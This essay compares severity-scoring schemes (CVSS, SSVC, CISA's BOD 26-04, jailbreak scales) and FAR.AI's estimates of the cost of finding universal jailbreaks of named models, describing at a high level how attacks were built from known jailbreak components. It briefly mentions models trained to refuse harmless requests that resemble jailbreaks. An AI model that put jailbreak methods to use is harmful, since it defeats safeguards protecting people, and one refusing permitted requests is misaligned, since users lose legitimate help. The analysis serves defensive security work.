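The best-known criticism of the CVSS formula comes from researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI). They argued in a 2018 paper that too many organisations use Base scores to decide how much risk a flaw poses to them, according to TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*. Wunder and colleagues quote them as also saying that nothing "empirically or theoretically justified" the formula. In *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, Mell, Spring and colleagues agree that the version 3 formula has features that the specification doesn't justify, and compare its results with the opinions of the people who maintain CVSS. A close match would give the formula some support, but would show only that it reproduces expert opinion.

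A formula needs numbers, but analysts rate flaws in ordered categories such as Low and High, so somebody has to choose a number for each category. Suppose two teams score the same two jailbreaks by adding up ratings for capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponization. One team counts Low as 1, Medium as 2 and High as 3, while the other counts them as 1, 3 and 9. The teams could rank the jailbreaks in a different order even if they agree on every rating.

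| Invented jailbreak | Gain | Breadth | Ease | Total with 1, 2, 3 | Total with 1, 3, 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: dangerous, but narrow and hard to use | High | Low | Low | 5 | 11 |
| B: moderate in every respect | Medium | Medium | Medium | 6 | 9 |

The first team would fix B first and the second would fix A first, although they agree on every rating. Both codings are defensible. Most people would choose 1, 2, 3 by default. The 1, 3, 9 coding makes each level three times as serious as the one below it, much like the exponential bands in Anthropic's draft scale. Averaging the ratings instead of adding them would produce the same reversal.

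Suppose jailbreak A is rated High on one axis and Low on breadth and ease, while jailbreak B is rated Medium on all three. If A's breadth and ease were Medium, A would outrank B under any numbers that kept Low, Medium and High in order. The ranking is independent of the numbers in this way only when one jailbreak is at least as bad as the other on every axis. Otherwise, somebody has to decide how to weigh the ratings, in this case whether one High outweighs three Mediums. This is a judgement about harm, and choosing the numbers for a formula settles it without anyone noticing. Comparing only the highest or the middle of the three ratings would avoid the arithmetic but still require that judgement, because A is worse on the highest rating and B is worse on the middle one.

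Even the statistics that researchers use to study ratings can depend on how the values are spaced. Wunder and colleagues also asked raters to score a flaw in which an attacker intercepts network traffic. About 60 per cent chose Network as the Attack Vector and nearly 30 per cent chose Adjacent. The split was similar for the Chrome flaw, but Finn's coefficient is 0.75 for this flaw and 0.33 for the Chrome one. The coefficient treats the values as equally spaced, so a split between Network and Adjacent, which are one step apart, counts as less disagreement than a split between Network and Local, which are two steps apart. A researcher who treated the values as plain labels would have found about the same amount of disagreement over both flaws.

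CVSS 4.0 mostly avoids the problem because experts ranked its sets of vectors directly, while AIVSS and the Forum's framework still add ordinal values.

### Does it lead to better decisions?

SEI's researchers also developed SSVC, which has no formula. In the version for companies that make software, an analyst answers these questions:

- Is anyone exploiting the flaw, is there only a proof of concept, or is there neither?
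- How useful is the flaw to an attacker? The answer is "super effective" if the attacker can automate the attack and each target yields a lot, "efficient" if only one of these is true, and "laborious" if neither is.
- Does the attacker get partial or total control?
- Is the effect on public safety minimal or significant?

Each combination of answers leads to an action, from deferring the fix to making it immediately. In Mansour Bahar and Wazan's ratings, a flaw with a proof of concept and "efficient" usefulness is Immediate if control is total and the safety effect is significant, and Scheduled if control is partial and the effect is minimal. A manager who disagrees can point to the branch they think is wrong.

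The US government based its repair deadlines for federal agencies on this method in Binding Operational Directive (BOD) 26-04, which CISA (2026) issued on 10 June 2026. The directive requires agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and allows them to put off low-risk ones, in some cases until a system's next major upgrade, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*. When agencies fix the most serious flaws, they must also check whether an attacker has already got in.

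The directive consolidates two older ones, BOD 19-02 and BOD 22-01. BOD 22-01 already relied on a list of flaws attackers were known to be using, so the change was less abrupt than a switch from severity to risk. runZero, a security company, says federal deadlines used to be mostly two or three weeks and occasionally one or three days, for reasons that were "a little mysterious". They now depend on whether the affected machine is publicly accessible and how valuable the flaw is to an attacker.

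Securin's *SSVC Just Got Teeth* explains that the directive has four decision points. Three describe the flaw: whether anyone is exploiting it, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control the attack gives them. The fourth is whether the machine is reachable from the internet, which replaces a vaguer question in SSVC about the organisation's circumstances. Software can work out automation and control from a CVSS vector, so the directive doesn't use the CVSS score but can still use the individual ratings behind it.

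There is good reason to expect the directive to improve decisions, because attackers use only a small share of known flaws and agencies can now stop hurrying to fix many of the others. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, CISA also expects AI to increase the number of flaws and shorten the time available to fix them, so knowing which fixes can wait will matter more. But the directive is too new to show whether it has reduced break-ins at agencies.

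A decision tree can also fail to separate flaws. Of the 56 attacks on language models that Mansour Bahar and Wazan rated, SSVC put 47 in the Immediate group, eight in Scheduled and one in Defer. A team told to fix 84 per cent of its reports immediately learns little about which to fix first. Nearly all the attacks had a proof of concept and most were easy to automate, so the questions on those points did little to separate them. CISA's question about internet access would be no better, since anyone can reach a public chatbot. A useful tree for jailbreaks would need questions whose answers vary between them, such as what the attacker gains beyond public tools and whether the technique is already public.

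The scheme a team picks can considerably change the order in which it fixes flaws. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compares several scoring systems on the same flaws from Microsoft's monthly security updates and finds mostly weak correlations between their rankings. Some of this is expected, because the systems measure different things. EPSS, for instance, forecasts exploitation and gives most flaws very low scores. But a company that adopts one system because it is popular may not realise that another would have led its engineers to work on different machines first.

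### Is it hard to game?

People can easily push severity ratings up or down on purpose, though nobody seems to have measured how often they do. One participant in the survey by Wunder and colleagues thought a missing protection deserved a Low score, and got one by "arbitrarily selecting" Physical as the Attack Vector. This would be visible in the vector but not in the score. Language models are easy to sway too. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for more distinct ratings of two attacks, it changed three of its values by one point each.

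Numbers and categories both give vendors a reason to argue for a lower rating when a flaw is near a boundary. A vendor facing a 9.0 needs to lower the score by only 0.1 to avoid Critical, and with several metrics to choose from, it can usually find a defensible way to do so. Under Microsoft's table, it would have to argue that the victim's action counted as interaction, which is a single argument that other people can follow. This gives categories a modest advantage, which disappears if the rules leave as much to judgement as Microsoft's phrase "the ease of exploitation" does.

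Whether other people can check a rating's inputs matters more than whether it uses categories or numbers. Whether a machine is reachable from the internet can be checked, and BOD 26-04 requires agencies to track it continuously and attest to their public addresses every quarter. Capability gain is the most influential input in Anthropic's draft and in the Forum's framework, but outsiders usually can't check it, whether it is written as "High" or as 3.

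### Why most schemes are hybrids

The main arguments for numbers are that they let a team sort hundreds of reports, that software can act on them automatically, and that disputes about a score narrow to disputes about its inputs.

Sorting is the strongest of these arguments for numbers, because a team with 47 attacks all rated Immediate still has to choose which to handle first. But when scores are close, the order may be mostly noise, given that people changed 43 per cent of their own severity ratings after nine months. The other two arguments don't really depend on numbers. Software can read "Network" as easily as 9.3. The dispute over EchoLeak's two scores could be traced to two metrics because both sides had published vectors, and SSVC records its answers in a similar string. Microsoft could do the same without introducing scores by publishing the row and the reasoning behind each rating.

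The case for categories is that they don't imply more precision than the evidence supports, readers can apply a written rule without a calculator, and each category can specify an action. Their weakness is that small disagreements near a boundary can have large consequences. Two people who nearly agree about a flaw may put it in adjacent categories, so that one gives it a deadline of three days and the other three months.

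In practice, schemes combine the two:

| Scheme | What the analyst supplies | How the scheme combines it | What comes out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVSS 4.0 | Named values | Lookup based on expert rankings, then small adjustments | Number and band |
| AIVSS 0.8 | A CVSS score, ten three-point factors, two multipliers | Formula | Number and band |
| Microsoft's table | Type of flaw, sensitivity of data, user interaction | Lookup | Band |
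| Google's AI rewards | Category, product tier, report quality | Lookup, then multipliers | Dollars |
| Anthropic's draft scale | Points on four axes | Addition, with discretion to raise the level | Level |
| Forum's framework | Four grades from 0 to 3 | Addition, with a floor and a ceiling | Band |
| BOD 26-04 | Answers to four questions | Decision tree | Deadline |

All of these schemes start with a person choosing from a short list, and most end with a category or an action. They differ mainly in the middle step, where some use arithmetic and others use a table or a tree. One CVSS user surveyed by Wunder and colleagues said, "While I like CVSS for the questions it asks, I dislike the scoring".

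For the jailbreak scales, the middle step could be a table too. The Forum's grades allow only 192 combinations with a capability gain above zero, and ranking them is feasible, since FIRST's experts ranked 270 sets of CVSS vectors. The Forum could then publish a table showing which band each combination falls in, so nobody would need to add grades or correct the sum with a floor and a ceiling. This would end arguments about what a total of 6 means, though people could still disagree about individual grades.

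### Measuring instead of judging

Some features of model behaviour are already numbers, such as the fraction of attempts on which a technique works and the cost of finding it. These quantities don't have the ordinal problem, because 40 per cent is twice 20 per cent and $200 is twice $100.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (29 July 2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI, announced an estimate of what it costs to find a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI's researchers broke known jailbreaks into components and combined them into new attacks, about 1,500 according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. They ran the attacks on four leading models with harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the requests in a domain.

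| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
| --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all domains, $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, so probably above $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, so probably above $14,000 |

The gap between $58 and $14,000 is a factor of about 240, which would be hard to express in grades from 0 to 3 or in any other set of four severity bands.

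The simplest way to calculate the cost of a universal jailbreak is to divide the total spent on a model by the number found. FAR.AI's technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), explains that this average can mislead because an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and because it doesn't show whether the successes were different techniques or minor variants of the same one.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 1,500 attacks cost $1 each to test and 100 of them work, so the simple average is $15 per success. If the successes are scattered at random, an attacker who tries the attacks in any order will spend about $15 before finding one. But suppose the attacks are 100 variants of each of 15 techniques, and only one technique works. An attacker who tries every variant of one technique before starting the next will go through seven useless techniques on average, and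 spend about $700. FAR.AI therefore separately estimates the cost of finding a single jailbreak.

The figures depend on an automated grader that classifies each answer as harmful or not. FAR.AI compared its grader with human judgements and found that it missed 21 of 85 harmful answers (25 per cent) from Gemini 3.1 Pro. If that rate held for all requests, a jailbreak that worked on every one would appear to work on only about 75 per cent, right at the threshold for counting as universal. Gemini may therefore be even cheaper to break than estimated.

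The same comparison covered Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but the samples for those models contained no harmful answers, so it couldn't measure how often the grader would miss one. That miss rate matters most for well-defended models, where the whole result is that testers found nothing harmful.

The choice of grader affects other measurements too. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six automated graders with human labels on two datasets. It finds that some agree with people much better than others and that the choice of grader is "an important source of variation". Two companies could therefore honestly report different success rates for the same jailbreak.

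Measurements can also lose their meaning once developers prepare for them. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that the rate of unsafe answers across all the systems tested rises from 11.08 per cent normally to 18.65 per cent under jailbreak attacks. The benchmark's designers expect developers to train models to refuse anything that looks like a known jailbreak, even if the request is harmless, and may test for this separately. FAR.AI held back some of its attacks.

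The benchmark's rate describes a whole system, so a triage team can't use it to rate a new jailbreak report, which requires information about that particular technique. FAR.AI's costs have the same limitation, although they are useful evidence of how easily attackers could discover a jailbreak of a given model.

FAR.AI says the dollar figures show how hard an attack is to find with its own tools, and aren't a market price. According to The Cognitive Revolution, the figures cover only API credits, the fees a developer charges for using a model, and leave out the attacker's time. The tests also deliberately excluded attackers who study each refusal and adjust. FAR.AI also says that for some models, an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The real cost could therefore be higher or lower than the estimate, so the comparison between models is more reliable than any single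 figure.

FAR.AI's largest omission is capability gain, which is how much a jailbroken model would help an attacker beyond what they could already do. A jailbreak of Grok 4.5 cost $24 to find, but if the model is no better at hacking than free tools, the Forum's framework would give the jailbreak a 0 for gain and leave it unrated. A jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 that cost $20,000 to find could be far more severe.
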